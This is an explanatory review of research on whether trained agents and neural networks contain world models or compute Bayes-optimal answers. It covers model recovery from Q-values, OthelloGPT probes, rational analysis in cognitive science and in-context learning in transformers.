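In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent took nearly optimal routes to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. The method is limited because certifying a transition requires its true probability, or a good estimate of it, so researchers can use it to audit an agent in a simulator but not to learn about an unknown environment.

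Where an agent performs badly, Lu and colleagues show how to construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Without an outside check, an observer could therefore infer the wrong environment and mistake the agent's errors for good decisions.

### Recovering a model from learned values

Many agents learn values rather than a model. For each state and action, a Q-value estimates the total discounted reward to come. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover the environment from these numbers. For a goal *g*, exact Q-values satisfy

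$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\bigr],$$

where *r* is the reward for reaching the next state *s′*, *V* is the value of being there and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses experience of the environment to find *Q*. Letcher and colleagues start from *Q* and the rewards and solve for *P*, a method they call P-learning.

One goal may not be enough, as the three-by-three grid shows. From the centre, "right" and "up" both lead to a cell one step from the top right corner, so they have the same value and we can't use it to tell which cell each leads to. If the agent also has values for reaching the top left corner, those values differ for the two actions, because "up" leads to a cell one step away and "right" to a cell three steps away. Distances to these two corners are enough to identify all nine cells. When actions have uncertain results, Letcher and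 colleagues prove that as many goals as there are states will generally be enough.

In experiments, very few goals were often enough to recover an accurate model. In a small environment of four connected rooms, one goal was enough for an almost perfect model when movement was predictable. It took four goals when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. For Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, agents trained on four goals for the fingertip's position learned inaccurate values, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Across networks of different sizes, better agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

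Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered Reacher model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, although the original agent had been trained only on position goals. The agent's values therefore contained enough information to control velocity. In another task, a car on a hill, they trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so a recovered model may reveal little about which goals an agent was trained on. The method has not been tried on very large environments, and it doesn't apply to agents that learn no Q-values.

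### What "contains" means

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone else can calculate the model from the agent's choices or values. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A look-up table with the best action for every history and every goal up to some depth meets their assumption with δ = 0. The recovery procedure would therefore extract an accurate model from a table that does no planning. Such a table would be enormous, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

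The theorem also implies nothing about whether the agent has an internal objective, because the agent receives its goal as an input from whoever is running the procedure. If a robot will carry out any goal on request, its competence is no evidence that it has a goal of its own. The theorem doesn't apply to the programs that walk to the top right corner of the grid, because they can't accept a different goal.

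Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, based on a network's internal activity rather than its behaviour. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn that activity into a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the description might be the robot's position on a floor plan. They would not count a table that lists the next board for every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves, however accurate.

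The definition includes further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the same description from the network's input, and "emergent" only if none can read it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine what the network does. For example, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was positive, and the researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value. The definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves out the effects of actions, which make up the entire world model in the theorems.

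### Orbits and board games

Good predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information, on the principle that this reveals the network's assumptions about the world. Its predictions of forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the correct forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

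This doesn't contradict the theorems. They recover a list of transition probabilities, and a network that accurately predicts a planet's next position has something similar, even if it has no concept of force. Kepler could describe the planets' orbits without Newton's explanation of them. The difference matters when the environment changes. If the star becomes heavier, for example, the old list is wrong even though Newton's law still holds. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

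The best-known evidence for a world model in a network comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. OthelloGPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. These probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The original work needed non-linear probes, but later work found that linear ones could read the board if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Changing the activity along the directions found by the linear probes also changed the moves that the network predicted, so the board representation has a causal effect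 on its predictions.

But a network can represent the board well without applying the rules of Othello in a general way. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short lists of if-then conditions described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal pattern makes a particular square legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern at a time, on squares away from the centre. In 7.7% of positions with that pattern, the probability of the legal move fell below 1% of its original value, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute too. Li and colleagues cite earlier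 studies which found that OthelloGPT relies on brittle heuristics despite its board representation, and conclude that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour.

The limits of what such networks learn show up when they have to predict more than one move. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned similar representations of the board. After training on about 140,000 real games, the models made illegal predictions 3–14% of the time when asked for one move, but 22–37% when asked for two. The error rate for one version of Mistral rose from 4.2% to 22.3%, though it would have been only about 8% if each move had an independent 4.2% chance of error. OthelloGPT was not trained to win. It learned from random legal moves, and it spreads its predictions evenly over all the legal squares, good and bad.

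## What did cognitive science learn from explaining behaviour as optimal?

Cognitive scientists have spent decades trying to infer how the mind works from how people behave, because they can't edit a human brain the way researchers edit OthelloGPT. In the 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson developed a detailed model of the mind's mechanisms, but he came to doubt that the methods of the time could show which of many such models was right. He complained that psychologists drew mechanisms from an "infinite grab bag" and justified them only by their fit to a set of experiments. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he proposed starting instead from the problem the mind faces and the best way to solve it.

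Anderson called this method rational analysis. Its predictions, Anderson explained in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), come from the statistics of the environment and not from assumptions about the structure of the mind. Reijula, in *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, sets out Anderson's six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system precisely.
2. Describe mathematically the surroundings that the system is suited to.
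3. Add only the most basic limits on how much it can compute.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Compare this with how people actually behave.
6. Refine the theory and repeat.

A simple task shows how this works. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, imagine an experiment in which people see bars of different lengths and sort them into two categories, A and B, with as few mistakes as possible. The categories are equally common. A-bars have an average length of 10 cm and B-bars 12 cm, and in both categories the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a bar of length *x* cm belongs to B:

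$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(x-11)}}.$$

An 11 cm bar is equally likely to be an A or a B, and an 11.5 cm bar has a 73% chance of being a B. The best policy is to answer "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it, which is right 84% of the time. Someone could follow this policy by calculating the probability for every bar, but someone who had only learned to answer "B" to anything longer than 11 cm would give the same answers.

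### Why forgetting has its shape

Anderson applied rational analysis to memory. The goal is to retrieve information when it is useful, and the main limitation is that searching memories takes time and effort. Suppose checking a memory takes effort *C* and finding a useful one has value *G*. A memory is then worth checking only if the chance of needing it is greater than *C*/*G*, so an ideal system would make memories less available as that chance falls.

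The environment determines how quickly it falls. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, measured this in headlines from the *New York Times*, parents' speech and electronic mail. For the headlines, they calculated the chance that a word would appear on a given day from the number of days since it last appeared. This chance followed a power function,

$$P = a\,t^{-b},$$

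where *t* is the time since the last appearance and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were one half, for example, a word with a 20% chance of reappearing after one day would have a 10% chance after four days and 5% after sixteen. If the chance instead halved every three days, it would also be 10% after four days, but only 0.6% after sixteen. Several studies have found that people's recall of events follows a power function too, with fast forgetting at first and much slower forgetting later. Anderson and Schooler found similar parallels for how often, and in what pattern, people had met an item before.

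This is a good explanation of why forgetting has the shape it does, but it leaves open how the brain produces that shape. The brain might estimate how likely it is to need each memory. Alternatively, each memory might fade exponentially at its own fixed rate. If those rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the average strength of the memories after time *t* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + mt},$$

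which is very close to a power function when *t* is large. A brain like this would forget in roughly the right way without estimating what it will need.

The two kinds of brain would behave differently if the environment changed. If old topics started to come up more often, a brain that estimates its needs could learn to forget more slowly, but one with fixed rates could not. As Reijula points out, a rational analysis shows how the best behaviour depends on the environment, but researchers need data from a range of environments to show that actual behaviour depends on it in the same way. Reijula argues that existing models rarely use such data.

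Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, raise several objections to the memory research. One, which they credit to Becker, is that people write headlines, so human memory may have shaped the pattern in the headlines rather than the reverse. The same worry applies to speech and email. Bowers and Davis also point out that some people with amnesia keep their older memories better than recent ones. Models of how the brain processes memories can explain this reversal, but it is hard to see how an account of optimal forgetting could. Healthy memory may still suit its environment, but the amnesia cases show that psychologists need to know the mechanism to predict what happens when memory breaks down.

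### Adjusting the problem to fit the answer

Most later work in this tradition uses Bayesian models, which have three main parts. The prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence arrives, the likelihood gives the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the utility function gives the value of each outcome. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love object that much of this research neglects mechanism. They compare such work to behaviourism, which also set aside what happens inside the head. They argue that data on mental processes constrain the models too little, and that modellers generally don't measure the environments they describe. The memory research avoids the second problem because Anderson and Schooler measured the environment.

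Bowers and Davis focus on how easily modellers can adjust the parts of a Bayesian model after seeing the data. Suppose that someone answers "A" to every bar shorter than 12 cm. This apparent mistake is the best policy for someone who believes that 88% of the bars are As. It is also the best policy for someone who thinks the categories are equally common but minds mistaking an A for a B about 7.4 times as much as the opposite error. The problem is that a modeller who can choose the prior or the utilities freely can make any cut-off optimal.

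Bowers and Davis discuss research on why objects tend to look slower when contrast is low, as in fog. In 2002, Weiss and colleagues explained this by assuming that people have a prior expectation that objects move slowly, and rely on it more when they can't see well. They said they had no direct evidence for this prior. When other researchers found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast, Stocker and Simoncelli replied that a prior that rises at high speeds would fit such a result.

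In another example, the explanation depended on which utilities the researchers assumed. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about letting in a goal if they didn't jump. That may well be true, but if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called waiting optimal too.

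The Wason selection task is a harder case. People see four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only the vowel and the odd number could disprove the rule, but fewer than 10% of people choose exactly those two. Most choose the vowel and the even number. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this choice is close to optimal if people want to know whether vowels and even numbers generally go together, and if both are rare. Reijula reports that their model fits the data very well when the probabilities of a vowel and an even number are 0.22 and 0.27.

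Oaksford and Chater had some independent reasons for assuming rarity, such as that most words pick out fairly narrow categories. However, Bowers and Davis point to a review of 65 experiments in which people judged whether conclusions followed from such rules. The same model fits those results only if the things the rule mentions are common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat a rule as a conjecture when asked to test it and as an assertion when asked to reason from it. This extra assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle of optimality.

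*Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on a paper by Jones and Love, sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if priors, likelihoods and utilities are unrestricted. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since every policy is optimal for some reward. Bowers and Davis accept that other psychological models can also be very flexible, but they object to the claim that Bayesian models are more constrained. Their remedy is to set the priors, likelihoods and utilities without looking at the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

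### When different mechanisms fit equally well

Even if researchers measure the prior properly, a good fit may not reveal the mechanism. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students for everyday predictions, such as how long a man aged 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 would live. They took the prior from actual life expectancies, and the students' answers were often close to optimal. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people were not using heuristics that ignore such priors. But Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a simple rule, which based each prediction on just two memories, fitted the data equally well. Later experiments favoured the Bayesian model over this rule, although Bowers and Davis complain that nobody had tested the model against more plausible alternatives.

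Defenders of the Bayesian approach say that critics have misunderstood it. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, say that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and representations and do compare rival models. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, add that Bowers and Davis didn't evaluate the approach against specific alternatives. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) question whether Bayesian explanations always go beyond observing that people perform nearly optimally.

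Zednik and Jäkel's more useful defence is that the optimal model is only the first step in reverse-engineering the mind. Once researchers know what problem a system solves, they can borrow methods from statistics and machine learning to suggest how the system might solve it, and then test those suggestions. Zednik and Jäkel admit that this may not work, and that different researchers may arrive at conflicting explanations. Their defence answers the charge that Bayesian researchers ignore mechanism, but it means that the optimal model can't identify the mechanism by itself.

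### Building in the cost of thinking

Anderson wanted to assume as little as possible about the mind's limits, because nobody can observe them directly. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, makes these limits part of the problem. The best procedure *h*, out of those that the brain could run, is the one that maximises

$$\text{expected payoff}(h) - \text{cost of running}(h).$$

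A person doesn't have to compare procedures to end up with the best one, because evolution or learning could have selected it. Herbert Simon thought that limited resources shape human thought, but he didn't assume that people make the best use of those resources.

*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) illustrates the approach with research on how people form categories. Suppose someone wants to predict which insects sting. Anderson's ideal solution considers every way of grouping the insects seen so far and weighs each grouping by its probability. This quickly becomes impossible, since there are more than 50 trillion ways to divide twenty insects into groups. Anderson therefore suggested that people settle on the most likely grouping after each insect and then consider only which group the next one belongs in, or whether it needs a new group.

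Sanborn and colleagues thought this shortcut was arbitrary, so they compared it with others. They used particle filters, which keep a limited number of candidate groupings, or "particles", and choose them at random in proportion to their probability. With 100 particles, the method came fairly close to the ideal solution, but with a single particle it best matched human behaviour, including two departures from the ideal. First, people's answers depend on the order in which they see the examples, as one would expect if they can't go back to groupings they have discarded. Second, if the ideal solution gives a grouping a 10% chance of being right, about 10% of people choose it.

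A penalty for computation could explain why people keep only one grouping. In simulations by Thomas Icard, ten particles did better than one when there was no such penalty. But the benefit of a second particle was only 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction, so even a small penalty would make one particle the better choice. Icard also found that always keeping the most likely grouping was slightly better than choosing at random, and suggested that the brain would need extra energy to remove the randomness. The penalty and the extra energy are guesses made to explain the behaviour, and are as easy to adjust as a prior. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that these guesses still need to improve predictions in other areas.

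When people estimate an unknown quantity, they often start from some number, the anchor, and adjust too little. Lieder and colleagues explain this anchoring bias by proposing that people stop adjusting when more thought isn't worth the effort. Their model also reproduces the puzzling finding that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they came up with the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter supplied it. Reproducing this pattern is better evidence for the model than matching the average size of the bias, because a rival explanation would have to account for the pattern too.

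### Errors as evidence of mechanism

Fleig-Goldstein argues that systematic departures from the optimum are among the best evidence about how the mind works, and compares them to wrong answers in an exam. Suppose two students each get a question right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over four wrong answers. Both will give the right answer 81% of the time if they work independently and 90% of the time if one copies the other, so a shared right answer is only weak evidence of copying. But the chance that both give one particular wrong answer is 0.0625% if they work independently and 2.5% if one copies, which is 40 times as high.

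Behaviour that exactly matches the optimum gives the least evidence about mechanism, because every mechanism that solves the problem fits it equally well. It still rules out mechanisms that can't solve the problem. Errors can distinguish between the remaining mechanisms if those mechanisms make different errors.

Different explanations sometimes fit the same behaviour. Suppose people call an 11.5 cm bar an A 27% of the time. They may be choosing each answer as often as it is likely to be right, or using the 11 cm cut-off but misjudging lengths by random errors of about 0.8 cm. These two explanations predict almost the same answers for bars of every length. An experimenter could separate them by changing the average lengths of A and B bars to 9 cm and 13 cm. The 11.5 cm bar is then much more likely to be a B, so people who match probabilities should call it an A only 12% of the time once they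 have learned the new categories. People who misjudge lengths should still call it an A 27% of the time, because the cut-off is still 11 cm.

Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that many causes can usually explain the same error. Researchers may also have miscalculated the ideal solution, or people may use a completely different method rather than approximating it. The assumption that people make the best use of their resources may also be wrong.

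Experiments on movement show how a new task can expose a shortcut. Trommershäuser and colleagues asked people to touch a green target on a screen while avoiding red penalty areas that partly overlapped it. In most cases, people's performance was indistinguishable from the best possible. But the best place to aim was always on an obvious line of symmetry. As Bowers and Davis describe, Wu and colleagues then used layouts where the best place to aim was off this line, and people performed much worse when it was far from the line. People had probably been using the symmetry to decide where to aim, which worked well in the original experiment.

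Researchers can also change what counts as success. Fleig-Goldstein mentions that Maloney and Mamassian proposed testing how learning transfers to new conditions, to distinguish a look-up table from a Bayesian calculation. In the bar task, an experimenter could announce that the penalty for mistaking an A for a B will now be 7.4 times the penalty for the opposite mistake. Someone who knows the probabilities and the penalties separately can work out that the cut-off should move to 12 cm, but someone who has only learned to answer "B" above 11 cm will have to learn a new rule by trial and error.

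## Does a network that matches the Bayes-optimal answer compute it the Bayesian way?

Psychologists usually have to guess which prior a person brings to a task. Researchers who train a network can choose the prior, because they decide which tasks it is trained on. They can work out the Bayes-optimal answer, which is the best possible answer given the evidence and the true distribution of tasks, and compare it with the network's answer. They can also look at the network's internal states.

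### Why training produces Bayesian predictions

Suppose a network with a memory predicts coin flips over many rounds. Each round uses a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is never given to the network. The network sees 20 flips, one at a time, and gives a probability of heads before each. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so a lower probability means a larger penalty.

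After *h* heads in *n* flips, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

After heads, tails, heads, the Bayes-optimal answer is 3/5. Training pushes the network towards 3/5 even though nobody programs it with Bayes' theorem. Of the rounds that begin heads, tails, heads, 60% continue with another head. In these rounds, a network that answers 3/5 has an average penalty of 0.971 bits, while one that answers 2/3, the share of heads so far, averages 0.985 bits. The same reasoning applies to every other sequence, so a network with the lowest possible average penalty must give the Bayes-optimal answer every time. The prior comes from the coins used in training. If most of them had favoured tails, so that the average coin landed heads one time in six (a Beta(1, 5) distribution), the best answer would be 1/3.

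*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a network's expected squared error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" measures how far the network's predictions are from the Bayes-optimal ones, and the "posterior variance" is the uncertainty that remains even after using the evidence perfectly. After heads, tails, heads, the Bayes-optimal estimate of the coin's bias is 0.6 and the posterior variance is 0.04. A network that estimates 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.1² = 0.05, and more training can remove only the 0.01. Wakayama and Suzuki prove, for a simplified kind of transformer (the type of network behind most language models), that the Bayes gap shrinks towards a small remainder as training includes more and longer examples.

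None of this settles how the network arrives at its answers. The optimal prediction depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. Over its twenty predictions the network could face any of 1,048,575 histories, but only 210 different pairs of counts. It could keep the two counts and apply the formula. Or it could keep only its latest prediction *p* and the number of flips so far, *n*, and correct *p* after each new flip:

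$$p \leftarrow p + \frac{x - p}{n + 3},$$

where *x* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Starting from 1/2, the sequence heads, tails, heads gives 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, exactly as the counts do. A third network might store a thousand possible biases and use Bayes' theorem to reweight them after every flip. Its predictions would be almost identical to the others', but it is the only one of the three that goes through the steps of Bayesian inference.

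### Can one machine simulate the other?

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained networks resemble the optimal agent internally as well as behaviourally. The networks were small and recurrent, meaning that they read one input at a time and carry an internal state forward. In ten tasks, they predicted coin flips or other random quantities. In four "bandit" tasks, they chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and had to balance learning about both machines against using the one that seemed better.

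Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, and the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal. Networks trained on 20-step rounds still did well when rounds lasted 30 steps. In the bandit tasks, matching the optimal agent isn't evidence that a network searches, because the optimal agent itself doesn't search when it acts. It picks the machine with the higher Gittins index, a score the researchers calculated in advance for each possible record of a machine's payouts.

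To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if there is a way to translate each of B's states into a state of A so that the two stay in step and give the same outputs. Since a network's states are long lists of numbers, they trained another small network to do the translation. They then measured how close the translated states were to the real ones and how closely the outputs matched.

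The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks often simulated the optimal agent poorly. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks keep distinctions that the optimal agent drops. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, since the counts are the same. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can map the optimal agent's single state to both. Training doesn't reward a network for merging them. The method may also have contributed to the failure, because the translation set only the few main directions of variation in the network's state and the researchers filled in the rest with averages.

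The simulation results add little to the behavioural evidence that the networks work like the optimal agent. In the coin task, the successful direction would work for any machine whose predictions are optimal for every possible sequence. Such a machine's states must distinguish between different counts, because otherwise some later prediction would be wrong. Its states can therefore always be translated into counts, so the optimal agent can simulate it. A look-up table with a separate entry for every history would pass this test perfectly but fail the reverse one, which the networks also often failed. The networks were probably not tables, since a table for 20-step rounds has no entries for step 30.

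Comparing states alone can be misleading. Untrained networks in the study often scored about as well as trained ones on this measure, especially in the bandit tasks. A large network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a flexible translation can recover the counts even though the network does nothing useful with them. Probes have the same weakness. Comparing outputs as well helps, because the untrained network's predictions are wrong.

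The coin task may also be unusually easy. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) describes tests on problems where the exact answer is known and memorising is impossible. Small transformers matched the optimal probabilities to within a thousandth of a bit or better. LSTMs, the type of recurrent network Mikulik and colleagues used, could accumulate evidence about something fixed, such as a coin's bias, but could not track a hidden state that changes over time. So a network can be Bayes-optimal on coin flips without having a general method of Bayesian inference.

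### Predicting a network from its training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) apply rational analysis to transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They work out what the best predictions would be if a network had to balance accuracy against simplicity, then check whether real networks make them.

Suppose training uses only two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. A *memorising predictor* assumes every coin is one of these two. After heads, tails, heads, it gives the 80% coin a probability of 0.8, so its predicted chance of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A *generalising predictor* assumes the bias could be anything and predicts 0.6. The memorising predictor is better on the training coins but can be badly wrong about a new one. If a new coin lands heads 60 times in 100 flips, the memorising predictor gives the 80% coin a probability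 of almost 1, so it predicts heads with a probability of about 0.8, while the generalising predictor gives 0.598.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they often generalised first and memorised later.

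The researchers model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + *e*^−η), where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

*N* is the number of training steps and *D* the number of training tasks. Δ*L* is how much lower the average loss on the training tasks is for the memorising predictor than for the generalising one. The last term is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, estimated from how small standard compression programs can make each predictor's code and data. β controls how heavily complexity counts. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As *N* grows, so does the first term, and the network moves towards memorising. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 3 the memorising predictor has 95% of the weight.

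The formula also predicts when the network will switch. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time to the switch. More training tasks make memorising more complex, and the time to the switch did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour, across 11 training runs for each set-up. Without using the networks' weights, the model predicted their outputs with a mean *R*² of 0.97 in linear regression, where 1 would be perfect. Its mean rank correlation with the networks was 0.97 on the urns, and its mean agreement with them in classification was 0.92. It also predicted outputs well for combinations of *N* and *D* that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. These results strongly support the model, because the training tasks fix both priors in advance.

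Even so, the fit doesn't show how the network computes its answers. If the network answers 0.64 after heads, tails, heads, it may calculate 0.60 and 0.68 separately and average them, or it may calculate 0.64 directly. Several algorithms could also produce either predictor, as with the coin formula. And the network need not calculate η, which describes how training shapes it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model only on sequences from the training tasks, and that compressed length is a rough guide to how hard something is for a transformer to implement.

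Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a case where a network does use separate mechanisms. They trained transformers on the paths of several moving points, which interrupted one another, with a label marking which path was being shown. When an earlier path resumed, the network had to use the label to predict the first position. It could ignore the label when predicting the second, because the first position already showed which path had resumed. For each position, they removed as many of the network's internal connections as they could while keeping its ability to predict that position, and the remaining circuits were completely different. The network also learned to predict the second position much earlier in training. An ideal Bayesian predictor could predict both positions the same way, by combining all the evidence.

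### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In in-context learning, a model improves from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In the standard experiment, each prompt gives inputs and outputs from a new linear rule, followed by an input whose output the network must predict. The usual solution is least squares, which finds the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples. The 2022 paper *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* describes a transformer that came close to matching least squares. With inputs of 20 numbers each, the transformer's normalised error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares makes no error in either case.

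Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. In the simplest case, each input *x* is a single number and the rule is *y* = *wx*. If the slope *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η (a step size, unrelated to the η above) gives this prediction for a new input *x*′:

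$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x').$$

An attention layer lets a transformer gather information from other parts of its input. In a simplified version called linear attention, the layer multiplies the new input by each example's input to measure how well they match, then multiplies each example's output by its match and adds up the results. With suitable weights, this is the same sum as in a single gradient descent step. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.4. The matches are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, which is correct for a slope of 2. But if both examples are (1, 2), the result is 2.4 instead of 6, because a single step with a fixed learning rate often doesn't reach the best slope.

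The construction only shows that a transformer *could* run gradient descent. To test whether a trained one does, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random ten-dimensional problems and compared it with their construction. The two made nearly identical predictions, which also changed with the input in nearly the same way. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. Both did worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. This evidence is very strong because it concerns the network's weights as well as its behaviour.

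The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Networks with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of ordinary gradient descent. They were matched well by a modified version that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for their varying more in some directions than in others. For the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune ten additional parameters to get this match, and they could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without increasing the error.

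### Other algorithms that fit

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers behave more like a different algorithm, Iterative Newton. To find the slope by least squares, one has to divide by the sum of the squared inputs. Iterative Newton repeatedly improves an estimate of this division, and each step squares the remaining relative error. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor instead. If both start with an error of 60% and gradient descent removes 40% of its error at each step, they progress like this:

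| Steps | Error with gradient descent | Error with Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 22% | 13% |
| 3 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.03% |

Fu and colleagues trained a new readout for each layer of a transformer to measure how good the prediction was at that stage. In the middle layers, the error fell at about the rate of Iterative Newton, with each layer making as much progress as roughly three iterations. Gradient descent would need about 15 steps to match four steps of Iterative Newton, and hundreds of steps to match the progress made by some individual layers. The transformer also performed well on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, which slow gradient descent down.

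This is good evidence that these networks don't use ordinary gradient descent, but it still comes from comparing outputs. Fu and colleagues mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton, so the outputs may fit either method.

There are many more candidates. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that implement several standard methods, including least squares and ridge regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows how a linear-attention transformer can output the least-squares answer for a simple problem without gradient descent. It calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), extends this result to masked attention,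 where each position can use only earlier parts of the input, as in most language models.

A trained transformer may not use any textbook algorithm. Multiplying every output in a prompt by ten also multiplies the predictions of least squares, gradient descent starting at zero and Iterative Newton by ten. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on outputs from a different distribution than in training. Its accuracy fell sharply, although gradient descent would have handled the change. The network had apparently learned a method that works for the usual range of outputs, which is enough to look optimal on the training distribution.

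### From regression to language models

Language models learn from ordinary text rather than from millions of regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that earlier work trained networks specifically for in-context learning, then used the results to explain an ability that language models acquire without such training. They distinguish the claim that *some* transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that the weights of real language models do. They also point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, whereas LLaMa-7B, an older Meta model, has much less sparse weights.

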